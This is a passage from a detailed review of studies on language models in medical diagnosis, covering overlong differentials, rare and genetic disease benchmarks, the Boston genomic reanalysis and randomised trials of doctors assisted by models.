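Hou and colleagues found that as a hospital stay went on and the record grew, most models got worse at recommending tests and treatments but better at assessing the patient's condition. They suggest that long histories lead models to propose redundant tests and treatments, but their data support only part of this explanation. They scored test recommendations by recall, which unnecessary tests cannot lower, so the falling scores mean that models missed more of the tests patients needed. The treatment score did penalise extra treatments, but it also fell when a model left out the right one. To isolate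 the effect of length, researchers would have to give a model the same case with and without the repeated notes.

Models sometimes also treat irrelevant facts as evidence for a disease. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), five medical reviewers examined 130 instances in which evidence from a case strongly affected a model's diagnosis. They judged 111 to be valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. In some of the invalid instances, a model's support for allergic sinusitis or an asthma flare-up increased because the patient had not traveled recently. Irrelevant diseases can gain support this way, although it was uncommon in this sample. The reviewers also found that models often used a patient's background and history legitimately, which is a reason not to hide old diagnoses from a model altogether.

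### The cost of six extra diagnoses

Suppose a model adds six diseases to a differential and the patient has a 1 per cent chance of having each one. The doctor tests for all six, using tests with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. For each patient, the expected numbers of correct and false positive results are:

true positives = 6 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.054

false positives = 6 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.297, or about 0.30

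For 100 such patients, the doctor orders 600 tests, finds about five diseases and gets about 30 false alarms. If the errors are independent, roughly one patient in four has at least one false alarm. A positive result raises the probability of the disease tested for from 1 per cent to only 15 per cent.

These figures hold only if the doctor tests for everything on the list, which few doctors would do. If the record already rules out five of the six diseases and the doctor notices, the figures fall to a sixth, or 0.05 false positives and 0.009 true positives. The harm a long list does therefore depends heavily on who reads it. An experienced doctor may lose only a few seconds, while a junior doctor who is afraid to ignore the computer may order all six tests.

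Poor suggestions can also affect the doctor's own diagnosis. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's differentials helped less experienced doctors, but that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit. The study concerned misleading answers, so it does not show how much harm overlong lists do.

A repeated diagnosis rarely leads to an unnecessary test, because the doctor already knows the patient has the disease. The main problem is that it takes space on the list from new hypotheses. Repeats may also make the list look more reliable than it is, since the doctor can see at once that they are correct.

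### When an unlikely disease belongs on the list

By the same arithmetic, an unlikely disease can be worth listing if it is dangerous enough. If 1,000 patients each have a 1 per cent chance of having a disease, about ten have it. The same test finds nine of them and gives about 50 other patients a false alarm. If the disease is a tear in the aorta and early treatment saves a third of the patients found (an invented figure), the testing saves three lives. That may well be worth 50 false alarms if a scan can quickly rule out the disease in those patients. If the disease is a mild infection that clears up by itself, the same testing achieves almost nothing.

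Even for a cannot-miss diagnosis, testing does more harm than good once the disease is unlikely enough. If only one patient in 1,000 has the disease, testing 1,000 patients still produces about 50 false alarms and finds 0.9 cases on average. In that situation, the model should list the disease only if something in the record supports it, such as pain that spreads to the back. The doctor can often check that finding with a question or a brief examination, which costs far less than a laboratory test or scan.

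Reviewers do not always agree on which unlikely diseases belong in a differential diagnosis. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), reviewers criticised a model for leaving oesophageal spasm, a cramp of the gullet, off its list for a patient with a torn coronary artery. Oesophageal spasm can feel like heart pain, so a thorough list might include it, but it is much less dangerous than the tear, and a busy emergency doctor might have considered it unnecessary. A count of irrelevant entries would need a rule for such cases, and the rule should probably account for how much harm each disease could do.

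### When a known disease should come up again

A known disease belongs in the answer when it explains the new problem or has become worse. In the lung study, a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, was the second most common reference diagnosis, with 56 of 377 mentions. COPD was probably already in many of those patients' records, so a rule against repeating recorded diseases could have removed the correct answer for them.

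General practitioners also need to keep track of several diseases at once. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 70 real outpatient records and found that many answers left out too much. In the 45 cases where accompanying diseases and complications mattered, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, missed or misjudged them in 8, and the worst, a small medical model called HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, in 31. All ten are older models, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

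These reviewers required more than the correct disease name. In one case, two models described stage 5 chronic kidney disease, the most severe stage, as stage 3. A loose scoring rule would accept "chronic kidney disease" as correct, but the mistake could affect decisions about medicines and dialysis. In a case of high blood lipids, two models made the opposite kind of error by diagnosing kidney damage from diabetes in a patient who did not meet the criteria for it.

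The German trainees wanted ideas they had not considered, while Li, Yang and colleagues wanted a complete account of the patient's health. Both aims are reasonable, but an answer can be too long for the trainees and still leave out part of the patient's health. A model could serve both by listing new possibilities first, then changes in known diseases under a separate heading, with the finding that shows each change.

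### Shorter lists and other remedies

Jia and colleagues tested the effect of list length by varying the number of candidate diseases from one to ten. Their system combined a small language model with a database of medical knowledge. The last two columns below are calculated from their results, assuming every list was full.

| Candidate diseases | Recall | Precision | Correct entries per list | Correct entries gained per added place |
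|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 34.2% | 41.2% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 42.2% | 32.9% | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 49.4% | 24.3% | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 60.9% | 13.9% | 1.39 | 0.04 |

Each additional entry in the list was less useful than the one before. The first entry was correct more than half the time, but the last five together added only 0.18 correct diagnoses per patient, so a doctor would have to read about 28 of these later entries to find one more correct diagnosis. The answer key included old diseases, and some of those correct diagnoses may have been among them, which would make the later entries even less useful.

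The team settled on three candidates for their main dataset because they thought very long and very short lists were of little use to doctors. Three may not be the right number elsewhere, because the score gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed skin complaint, and no doctors used the lists. A stronger model might also rank the correct diagnosis near the top more often, which would make a short list safer.

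The same system includes a partial remedy for old diagnoses crowding out new ones. When it searched the database for candidate diseases, it gave current symptoms 63 per cent of the weight, diseases mentioned in the record 16 per cent and drugs 14 per cent. Weighting everything equally lowered precision from 32.9 to 29.9 per cent and recall from 42.2 to 41.2 per cent. Giving more weight to current symptoms therefore removed some wrong diagnoses without losing correct ones. The benefit might be larger if the answer key included only new diseases.

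Summarising the record first helped less. The model sorted each patient's information under headings such as main symptoms, past illnesses and medication before making a diagnosis. Without this step, precision and recall each fell by about half a point. The headings separate old illnesses from new symptoms, but they are not an instruction to leave the old ones out of the answer. A more direct prompt would list the confirmed diagnoses separately and ask only for new diseases, complications and signs of worsening. Researchers could compare it with an ordinary prompt on the same records, counting the repeats it removes and the correct diagnoses it loses.

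Jia and colleagues also had the model rate each candidate disease from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted the symptoms, the history and other parts of the record. The system kept a disease if its ratings added up to more than 60 per cent of the maximum. Replacing this step with the best of the other prompts they tried lowered precision by 1.5 points and recall by 1.1, so the ratings helped slightly. But most totals were close to zero or the maximum, and moving the cut-off made little difference. Ratings like these can remove a few poor candidates, but they are not probabilities, and a doctor could not use them to decide whether a disease is likely enough to test for.

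## Genetic and specialist findings not connected to a disease

Shortening a list of possible diagnoses does not help if the right disease is missing from it. In one case, a breathless man's record included a GLA variant, corneal deposits and burning pain since boyhood, but the model never named Fabry disease. Clinicians describe this as a failure to connect findings to a disease. The failure can happen at several points, and the remedy depends on which one.

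### From a finding to a disease

Getting from this man's record to Fabry disease takes four steps:

- Noticing means picking the GLA variant out of a table that may have hundreds of rows, and the corneal deposits out of an old letter from the eye clinic.
- Interpreting means working out what each finding says about the patient, such as whether this variant damages the gene.
- Linking means recalling that damage to GLA causes Fabry disease, and that corneal deposits and burning pain are features of it.
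- Weighing means comparing Fabry disease with the other explanations. High blood pressure could explain the heart and kidneys but not the pain. Amiodarone, a heart drug, can cause the same corneal deposits, so the man's medication list matters too.

Interpreting a variant can be difficult because it depends on both the variant's classification and the disease's inheritance pattern. Laboratories sort variants into five classes, from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing), with "uncertain significance" in the middle. A dominant disease requires only one faulty copy of the gene, while a recessive disease requires two, so someone with one faulty copy of a recessive disease gene is usually a healthy carrier. GLA is on the X chromosome, and men have only one X chromosome, so a single harmful variant can give a man Fabry disease.

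A wrong final answer seldom reveals which step failed, but some tests narrow it down. Hager and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat had trouble recognising low laboratory results, which is a failure of interpretation. In *EarlyDx*, models found far more of the diagnoses stated in the record than of those they had to infer, which suggests that the trouble arises after they notice a finding.

Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, sorted wrong answers into five types that match these steps fairly well:

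| Type of error | Step |
|---|---|
| Missing a specific feature that the case states | Noticing |
| Seeing a finding but giving it the wrong cause | Interpreting |
| Not combining signs from several organs into one disease | Linking |
| Choosing a common disease despite clues to a rare one | Weighing |
| Ignoring negative results | Weighing |

Researchers tested four Chinese models on 28 cases of COPD and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage in places such as the ears, nose and windpipe. The models first named three possible diseases, then received more results and gave a final diagnosis. On COPD, accuracy stayed between 82 and 93 per cent throughout. On relapsing polychondritis, DeepSeek-V3 improved from 9 correct cases to 20, and Doubao 1.5 from 10 to 22.

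The models therefore contained information about the rare disease and could often name it once the evidence was strong. Their remaining errors came especially from missing features and failing to account for negative results. The test may have made features harder to detect than usual, because the researchers replaced technical terms with words a patient might use. It also left out patients with other significant illnesses, which probably made the evidence easier to weigh. No doctors took the test, and a doctor might also miss relapsing polychondritis at the first stage.

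Errors in *SUP-MIMIC*, the test with contradictory evidence, also suggest that models have trouble weighing evidence. Failure to combine the evidence accounted for 34.0 per cent of the errors. Another 20.3 per cent came from leaving out a biomarker, a measurable sign of disease such as a substance in the blood. The model may have missed the biomarker or given it too little weight, so the cause of these errors is unclear.

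### AMIE and the heart specialists

Diagnosing an inherited heart disease can require scans, heart tracings, exercise tests and genetic results, each with its own vocabulary. *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model system for diagnostic conversations, on 204 consecutive patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. AMIE drafted an assessment, searched the web and revised its draft. Three general cardiologists without special training in heart genetics assessed the same patients.

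AMIE and the cardiologists worked only from written reports. They gave a diagnosis and a plan, then saw any genetic results and said whether these changed their answers. Genetic results were available for 147 patients. Four specialists from the clinic judged the responses without knowing who had written them.

| Specialists' judgement | AMIE | General cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Response has a clinically significant error | 20.6% | 10.8% |
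| Response has content it should not have | 29.4% | 15.2% |
| Response omits important content | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| Explanation of the genetic results preferred | 38.2% | 28.9% |

The difference in omissions was not statistically significant. On the genetic results, the specialists had no preference in the other 30.4 per cent of cases, and AMIE's lead was only just significant.

AMIE's explanations of genetic results were therefore at least as good as the cardiologists' on average, but some contained serious mistakes. According to a summary of the specialists' comments, AMIE's explanations described carriers as having the disease and misinterpreted both variants of uncertain significance and negative genetic tests in patients with clear signs of disease. A negative test does not rule out an inherited disease, because the cause may lie in a gene that the test did not cover or that nobody has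 discovered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the summary and a specialist reviewed it, but it does not include how often each mistake occurred.

Omissions made up 92 per cent of the significant errors that specialists described in the cardiologists' responses. The cardiologists missed diagnoses, overlooked abnormal scan findings or forgot to recommend tests for the patient's relatives. Even when a genetic test had found a harmful variant, they often left it out of their plans. About 65 per cent of AMIE's errors involved potentially unnecessary care, mostly extra or repeated scans and heart monitoring, and 9 per cent involved unnecessary invasive procedures.

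One 69-year-old patient had a slightly thickened wall between the heart's two main chambers and a heart valve that moved abnormally. The cardiologist concluded that the patient had no genetic heart disease and didn't need a referral. AMIE suggested hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, and recommended a specialist clinic. It also listed Fabry disease as an alternative and suggested the enzyme test for it. The patient did have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, which the cardiologist had missed.

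After two months, the cardiologists saw AMIE's responses and could revise their own. The specialists preferred the revised version in 63.7 per cent of cases and the original in 3.4 per cent. For the genetic explanations, they preferred the revised version in only 18.6 per cent of cases and the original in 4.4 per cent. No group revised its answers without AMIE, so a second look at the case may account for some of the improvement.

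The later paper in *Nature Medicine*, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, reports a different experiment, in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 cases with or without a newer version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stanford University's *Large Language Models To Improve the Quality of Care of Cardiology Patients*, which appears to be this trial's registration, states that two cardiologists would assess each case and that the model's help would be randomly assigned.

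| Specialists' comments on responses | Without AMIE | With AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant errors | 22 | 15 |
| Missing genetic tests or family screening | 10 | 5 |
| Speculative or overreaching diagnoses | 4 | 7 |
| Leaps in logic | 2 | 4 |

The counts suggest that AMIE reminded cardiologists of genetic causes but also made some far-fetched suggestions. This evidence is weak because Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the comments, most of the numbers are very small, and specialists did not comment on every response. One cardiologist with AMIE's help still missed that a patient had taken Adriamycin, a cancer drug that can damage the heart, so clinicians still need to check for ordinary causes even when a genetic one is plausible.

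Some clinically significant findings never reached the model because the written reports left them out. Seven of the nine cardiologists reported at least one patient whose original images showed such a finding, and one reported this in a fifth of cases. Even a better model would miss these findings if it received only the report.

### Genetic diseases without DNA data

*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compared seven language models with Exomiser on 5,213 published patients with 378 genetic diseases. Experts had already turned each case report into coded phenotypes, so the comparison tested linking and weighing findings almost in isolation. The codes averaged 16 per patient and included features that doctors had looked for and not found. Exomiser received the codes themselves, and the language models received them as text.

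| Correct disease | Exomiser | o1-preview | Meditron3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 35.5% | 23.6% | 19% |
| In the first three | 46.3% | 31.2% | 28% |
| In the first ten | 58.5% | 36.8% | 31% |

o1-preview was the best of the language models, and Meditron3-70B was the best of the three built for medicine. In 63.2 per cent of cases, o1-preview did not have the correct disease anywhere in its first ten, a much worse result than on the journal cases that Brodeur and colleagues used. The rarity of the diseases probably explains much of the difference. The input may also have mattered, because a list of features lacks the story in which an expert writer places them.

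Neither the language models nor Exomiser received any DNA data, so these results do not show that the models fail to connect a gene to its disease. In practice, laboratories can run Exomiser with a patient's sequence as well as the coded features. Most of the models date from 2024, so the 12-point gap in how often the correct diagnosis ranked first may not hold for current models.

The format may have favoured Exomiser, which was designed for coded phenotypes. The Monarch Initiative, which makes Exomiser, also produced the disease catalogue that *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* used for scoring. However, the lenient scoring of genetic subtypes helps a language model that answers in general terms. The gap of more than 20 points in top-ten accuracy is too large for a few disputed disease names to explain.

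*Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a less tidy input, the clinical summaries of 90 patients. The network is a US programme for patients whom other doctors have been unable to diagnose. The median time from these patients' first symptoms to the end of the evaluation was 7.6 years. The models read each patient's summary, an intake document that could include earlier genetic results, and listed possible genetic and non-genetic diseases.

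GPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for 12 patients (13.3 per cent), and a small version of Llama 3.1 did so for 9 (10.0 per cent). The network's doctors had reached the exact diagnosis by clinical review for 5 (5.6 per cent). If lists with the right condition but the wrong genetic subtype are also counted, the totals rise to 21 patients for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama.

Only GPT-4o's advantage over the doctors was statistically significant (P = 0.001), and that P value overstates the certainty. The calculation treated the doctors' diagnosis rate of 5.6 per cent as exact, although they diagnosed only five patients. A better test would compare the model and the doctors patient by patient, and would give a P value between about 0.02 and 0.14, depending on how many of those five patients GPT-4o also diagnosed.

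The doctors were also at a disadvantage because the patients received their diagnoses between 2016 and 2024, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, may have been trained on descriptions of diseases published after the doctors' review. The model could list several diseases without having to justify any of them. The study is still useful evidence that language models are not uniquely bad at this task, since experienced specialists almost always failed too when they had only the clinical information.

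In an example list from the study, one of the two models suggested two diagnoses without connecting the evidence for them. The patient had personality changes, shrinkage of the front and sides of the brain, and a family history of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The model listed frontotemporal dementia first but counted the lack of a clear family history against it. It listed ALS second because of the family history. Under both diseases, it suggested testing a gene called C9orf72.

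A change in C9orf72 can cause either ALS or frontotemporal dementia, and one family may have members with each. The relative with ALS was therefore evidence for an inherited form of frontotemporal dementia, but the model treated the family history as evidence against it. Whatever the patient's actual diagnosis, the model had identified the relevant facts and had information about the gene, but failed to combine them.

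### Why accuracy figures for rare diseases vary so much

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, pooled 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. On average, the systems ranked the correct disease first in 43.3 per cent of cases. The results varied far more than chance could explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

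Much of the variation came from the choice of test. The pooled figure was 21.7 per cent on the Phenopacket Store, the collection used in the Exomiser comparison, and 52.0 per cent on RareBench, another set of rare-disease cases. In the Phenopacket Store, 52.8 per cent of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29.3 per cent in RareBench. The figure for even a single system, DeepRare, ranged from 29 to 73 per cent across seven collections.

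Rarity is only part of the reason. A third collection had about the same share of extremely rare diseases as RareBench, but systems scored only 16 to 20 per cent on it. It contained one patient for each disease. Parts of RareBench contained many patients with the same disease, so a system that recognises one well-described disease can diagnose all of those patients correctly.

Training on patient records does not necessarily teach a model to link findings to diseases absent from those records. The model MINT ranked the correct disease first in 47.6 per cent of cases when the disease had appeared in its training data, but in only 7.0 per cent when it had not. A system that looked up information while working on the case did better on the unfamiliar diseases, but still reached only 13.8 per cent.

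Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results at high risk of bias. For 18 of them, the models' training data might have included the test cases or their answers. No study followed new patients or measured whether a model shortened the wait for a diagnosis. For a hospital, the differences between collections are therefore more informative than the average, because they show how much a result depends on the patients.

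### Adding variants to the symptoms

Very few studies in the meta-analysis gave a model any genetic data. The DeepRare system ranked the correct disease first in 57.2 per cent of cases from coded phenotypes alone, and in 69.1 per cent when it also had data from exome sequencing, which reads the parts of the genome that code for proteins. The system could therefore use DNA data, at least after software had put it into a suitable form.

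Another system, RareSeek, received the variants but no symptoms and ranked the correct disease first in 47.9 per cent of cases. This result looks poor because the input held only the variants that experts had already identified as the cause, about one per patient, which left almost nothing to notice or interpret. However, many genes can cause more than one disease, and a doctor would need the symptoms to choose between them.

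Software can also do the searching before the language model starts. In *LA-MARRVEL*, Lee, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested such a system on solved cases from three groups of patients with rare diseases. An established program, AI-MARRVEL, first ranked the patient's genes. A language model then received the top 100 along with the patient's features, the typical features of each linked disease, the inheritance pattern and data on each variant. The model ranked these genes ten times, and a voting rule combined the rankings.

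| System | Correct gene first |
|---|---|
| Claude, prompted on its own | about 12–15% |
| LIRICAL, an older phenotype-based program | about 31% |
| Exomiser | about 50% |
| LA-MARRVEL | about 78% |

Claude scored in the same low range with and without its extended reasoning setting. Its first 100 genes included the right one in only about 70 to 76 per cent of cases, so it often failed to retrieve the right gene at all. LA-MARRVEL largely avoided this problem because AI-MARRVEL had already found the candidates. LA-MARRVEL was only about 5 to 20 points better than AI-MARRVEL near the top of the list, so the language model itself contributed less than it appears to in the table.

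Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell most without the patient's features. It fell next most without the typical features of each disease, and removing all information about the diseases lowered it little further. A disease's name alone was evidently not enough for the model to connect the patient's findings to it. For Stormorken syndrome, for example, the prompt also needed to list short stature, weak muscles and nosebleeds. Designers can fix this failure by adding such descriptions.

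The language model also made some correct rankings worse. AI-MARRVEL had put the right gene first for 229 patients, and LA-MARRVEL moved it down for 20 of them, or 9 per cent. A laboratory could limit this harm by showing the case reviewer both rankings.

LA-MARRVEL generates a written reason for each ranking, but the reason can be bad even when the ranking is correct. For one patient, it correctly moved the gene CHD8 from 13th place to first. Its explanation counted the patient's short chin as related to the pointed chin seen in the disease, while describing the two as opposites. It also described the patient's high cognitive abilities as compatible with a disorder of intellectual development. A second model-written explanation of the same case instead referred to the patient's intellectual disability.

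The explanation also used the wrong classification code from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. It listed the good match with the patient's symptoms under PS4, which is for strong evidence that a variant is more common in patients than in other people. The correct code was PP4, which is for a highly specific set of symptoms and counts for much less. Someone who trusted the explanation could have classified the variant as more harmful than the evidence allowed. A score based only on whether the right gene is ranked first would miss both problems.

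### The Boston reanalysis

The strongest evidence that a language model can connect genetic findings to a disease comes from a Boston Children's Hospital study in *NEJM AI*. Researchers used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model to reanalyse the cases of 376 patients whom specialists had been unable to diagnose. Doctors confirmed a diagnosis in 18 of them, or 4.8 per cent, according to OpenAI's account of the study, *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026).

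People and ordinary software prepared the data before the model received it. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the transcript of a discussion with three of the researchers, Alan Beggs explains that a patient's genetic data start as a table of about 500,000 differences from the reference sequence. Analysts remove those that are common in the population, which leaves up to 10,000. The model received this shorter table with coded phenotypes, the patient's age and sex, and sometimes a doctor's notes. The table listed each variant's rarity, its likely effect on the protein, any existing classification and the quality of the reading. Most cases also included data from both parents.

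The team developed its instructions on patients with known diagnoses. Run twice on each patient, the model found the correct gene and variant both times for 48 of 51 patients with various rare diseases, and the correct diagnosis both times for 45 of 57 patients with nerve or muscle diseases. In another 15 cases it always named the correct gene, but it found both disease-causing variants in only 12.

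These figures are optimistic because the researchers had adjusted the instructions after seeing the model's mistakes on solved cases. One of them, Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI, says in the discussion that accuracy rose to 80 or 90 per cent as they made these changes. For example, they had to instruct the model not to rely on a variant that the sequencing machine had read too few times. The model could also search the literature, which may have included reports on some of the solved patients.

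The unsolved patients are a better test, since nobody on the team knew the answer. The yield differed greatly between groups:

| Patients | Cases | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 (10.0%) |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 (6.6%) |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 (1.0%) |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 (13.3%) |

The children who had died suddenly made up more than half of the cases and lowered the overall yield. Few of those deaths may have a single-gene cause, so a low yield among these children is weak evidence about the model's performance. Among the other patients, the yield was 16 in 176, or 9.1 per cent.

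Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, meaning that someone outside the research team had already made them but the team's records did not show it. The other 11, or 2.9 per cent of the 376 cases, were new to everyone. These 11 matter most for patients, but a rediscovery is nearly as good for testing the model because the answer was missing from its input.

One case of early psychosis required all four steps. The model identified a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 and inferred that a piece of the chromosome was missing, although the table did not list the deletion. It linked the deletion to DiGeorge syndrome, which accounted for the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion. In another case, the model named two genes that together explained the patient's muscle and developmental symptoms, despite instructions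 to find a single cause.

Other diagnoses were much simpler. Catherine Brownstein, another of the researchers, says that some patients had a known harmful variant in a gene that nobody had connected to their symptoms when the team first examined these patients. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Conventional software that rechecks old cases against current databases might have found some of these.

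The study did not compare the language model with an ordinary reanalysis. OpenAI notes that other reanalyses of heavily reviewed cases also report single-digit gains, so 4.8 per cent is within the usual range. The result shows that a language model can help find missed diagnoses, but not that it finds more than an ordinary reanalysis would.

### False leads and human checking

Most of the model's suggestions must have been wrong or impossible to confirm. According to Beggs, it usually proposed two to six genetic changes per patient, and sometimes none was right. For 376 patients, that is 750 to 2,260 suggestions and 18 diagnoses, or one diagnosis for every 42 to 125 suggestions. The estimate is rough because some diagnoses involve two genetic changes and the usual range may not apply to every patient.

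At least two team members reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by discussion. A finding counted as a diagnosis only if they classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team gave the result to the family. The researchers did not measure how much work the false leads caused or whether the model saved time.

Brownstein says that an analyst may spend several hours on one variant before ruling it out. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every suggestion (a figure invented for illustration), the team would have spent between 42 and 125 hours per diagnosis. That might be a good use of time for a family that has waited many years, when the alternative is to search thousands of variants by hand, but it would be impossible in an emergency department.

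The model's confidence ratings could reduce the reviewers' work. On the solved cases, the average rating was 85.6 out of 100 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for wrong or missing ones. The reviewers used the ratings to decide where to look first, which makes sense, but they may have examined low-rated suggestions less thoroughly and missed a diagnosis. The study cannot show how often this happened, because most of the 358 patients without a confirmed diagnosis still have no known answer to check against.

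For a patient with vitiligo, a disease in which the skin loses its colour, the model suggested a link to a small deletion in the gene S1PR1 and pieced together a possible mechanism from several papers. Brownstein was sceptical at first but found the reasoning solid. The link still needs laboratory work, and the team did not count it among the 18 diagnoses. A doctor without Brownstein's expertise would have had little way to tell the suggestion from a convincing mistake.

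### Model, input or workflow?

The effect of newer models is the least certain. In four studies that tested models on the Phenopacket Store without outside information, the models ranked the correct disease first in about 19 to 24 per cent of cases, but none of the studies used a model from late 2026. The Boston team used o3, a newer model than the Exomiser comparison used, but it also supplied variants, allowed literature searches and gave experts the final decision on the answers. Shringarpure did not recall the team testing any other model. The team's success therefore cannot be credited to o3 alone.

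Running a current model on the 5,213 cases would be an easy way to measure progress, because the prompts are public. However, the model may have seen public cases in training, so testing on unpublished patient cases would be more reliable, especially if the old and new models received identical input.

The evidence for the effect of input is stronger because some studies changed only the input. DeepRare improved when it received exome data, and LA-MARRVEL got worse when Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions of patients and diseases. Workflow matters about as much as input. In the four papers that compared a plain model with an enhanced version on the same cases, the enhanced version was better by 4.5 to 36 percentage points. The enhancements included searching for information, working in several steps and further training.

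Preparing the data and searching for information mainly help a model notice findings and link them to a disease. Software can filter a variant table, and a database can supply the features of a disease that the model has little information about. These aids improve how the model interprets and weighs findings less reliably. AMIE misread genetic results even though it could search the web, and LA-MARRVEL explained away a mismatch despite having the right facts in its prompt. The Boston researchers also relied most on expert review for interpretation and weighing.

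Hospital wards rarely have a filtered variant table and a curated list of phenotypes for every patient. Shringarpure hopes a future model will work from the full medical record and whole genome file without this preparation, but the team has not tested this. Until someone does, the Boston result applies to specialist centres that can prepare the data and check the answers. It gives little indication of whether a model would find the GLA variant in the breathless man's ordinary record.

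## Randomised trials of doctors using a language model

Patients receive a model's diagnosis through a doctor, who may already hold a different opinion. Trials have therefore measured how well doctors diagnose with a model's help. The results range from no improvement to a gain of about 28 percentage points, and high-scoring models have sometimes helped doctors very little.

### What lies between the model's score and the doctor's

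Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 60 of 100 cases correctly and a model diagnoses 80. The model is right in 52 of the doctor's 60 cases and in 28 of the 40 that the doctor missed. A doctor who copied every answer from the model would score 80, and one who could always tell which of the two was right would score 88. But a doctor who accepts only 7 of the 28 useful corrections, and gives up a correct diagnosis in 4 of the 8 cases where the model is wrong, scores 63. (All these figures are invented.)

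accuracy with help = d × (1 − h) + (1 − d) × g

Here d is the doctor's accuracy alone, g is the share of the doctor's misses that the model's help corrects, and h is the share of the doctor's correct diagnoses that it turns into misses. For the last doctor, g is 7 ÷ 40 and h is 4 ÷ 60. Testing the model alone cannot measure g or h, because both depend on which suggestions the doctor accepts.

### The first trials with GPT-4

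In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with or without GPT-4 for an hour on up to six written cases. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 per cent and outscored the doctors working without it by an estimated 16 points (2 to 30). Brodeur and colleagues later used these doctors' scores as the comparison for the Landmark cases.

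GPT-4's 16-point lead comes from 18 answers, three for each case, to a prompt the researchers had refined. The Landmark checklist also includes points for reasons, so a doctor who took the right diagnosis from GPT-4 but wrote down few reasons would still have scored below it. The odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high for doctors with GPT-4 as for those without it, but the confidence interval was 0.9 to 4.0, so the trial could not establish a benefit or rule out a useful one.

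GPT-4 helped more with decisions about treatment and next steps. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a trial in which 92 doctors worked on five management vignettes. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Part of that gain may have come from longer answers, if the scoring rewarded length as the Grey Matters checklists did.

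### More correct diseases on the list, but the same first choice

In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested a Google model they had trained further on medical text. Twenty internists read 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with two internists assigned to each case. Both first wrote a differential diagnosis without help. One then revised theirs using search engines and other ordinary resources, while the other could also use the model.

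| | Correct disease first | Correct disease in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before any help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with the model | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| Model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

The model helped doctors include the right disease in their lists but hardly helped them rank it first. Their lists were slightly longer, averaging 7.6 entries against 6.9 for doctors using search. The extra entries were probably relevant, because specialists rated the lists written with the model as more appropriate (4.06 against 3.80 out of 5). Revising a list took just over seven minutes with either the model or search.

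Search alone raised doctors' top-ten accuracy by about 11 points, and the model added 7 more. Those 7 points are the fair estimate of the model's benefit, because a comparison with doctors using nothing would also have counted much of the improvement available from search.

### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might do better with training in writing prompts, or with prompts built into the software. Several of the same researchers then used built-in prompts in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse each case, compare its answer with the doctor's and criticise both. Seventy doctors worked on the same six cases as in the earlier trial, with the same scoring. The doctors were randomly assigned either to see the model's analysis before answering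 or to answer first and then revise.

Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82 per cent after revising their answers. The adjusted difference of 3 points was not significant (−1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

Doctors scored 75 per cent without the model, a figure taken from the first drafts of the doctor-first group. Both groups scored higher with the model. The doctor-first group's gain of 6.8 points includes any benefit from looking at a case a second time. The model-first group's lead of 9.9 points over those first drafts is a fairer comparison because doctors were randomly assigned to the two groups, although doctors who expect to revise an answer may take less care over the first draft.

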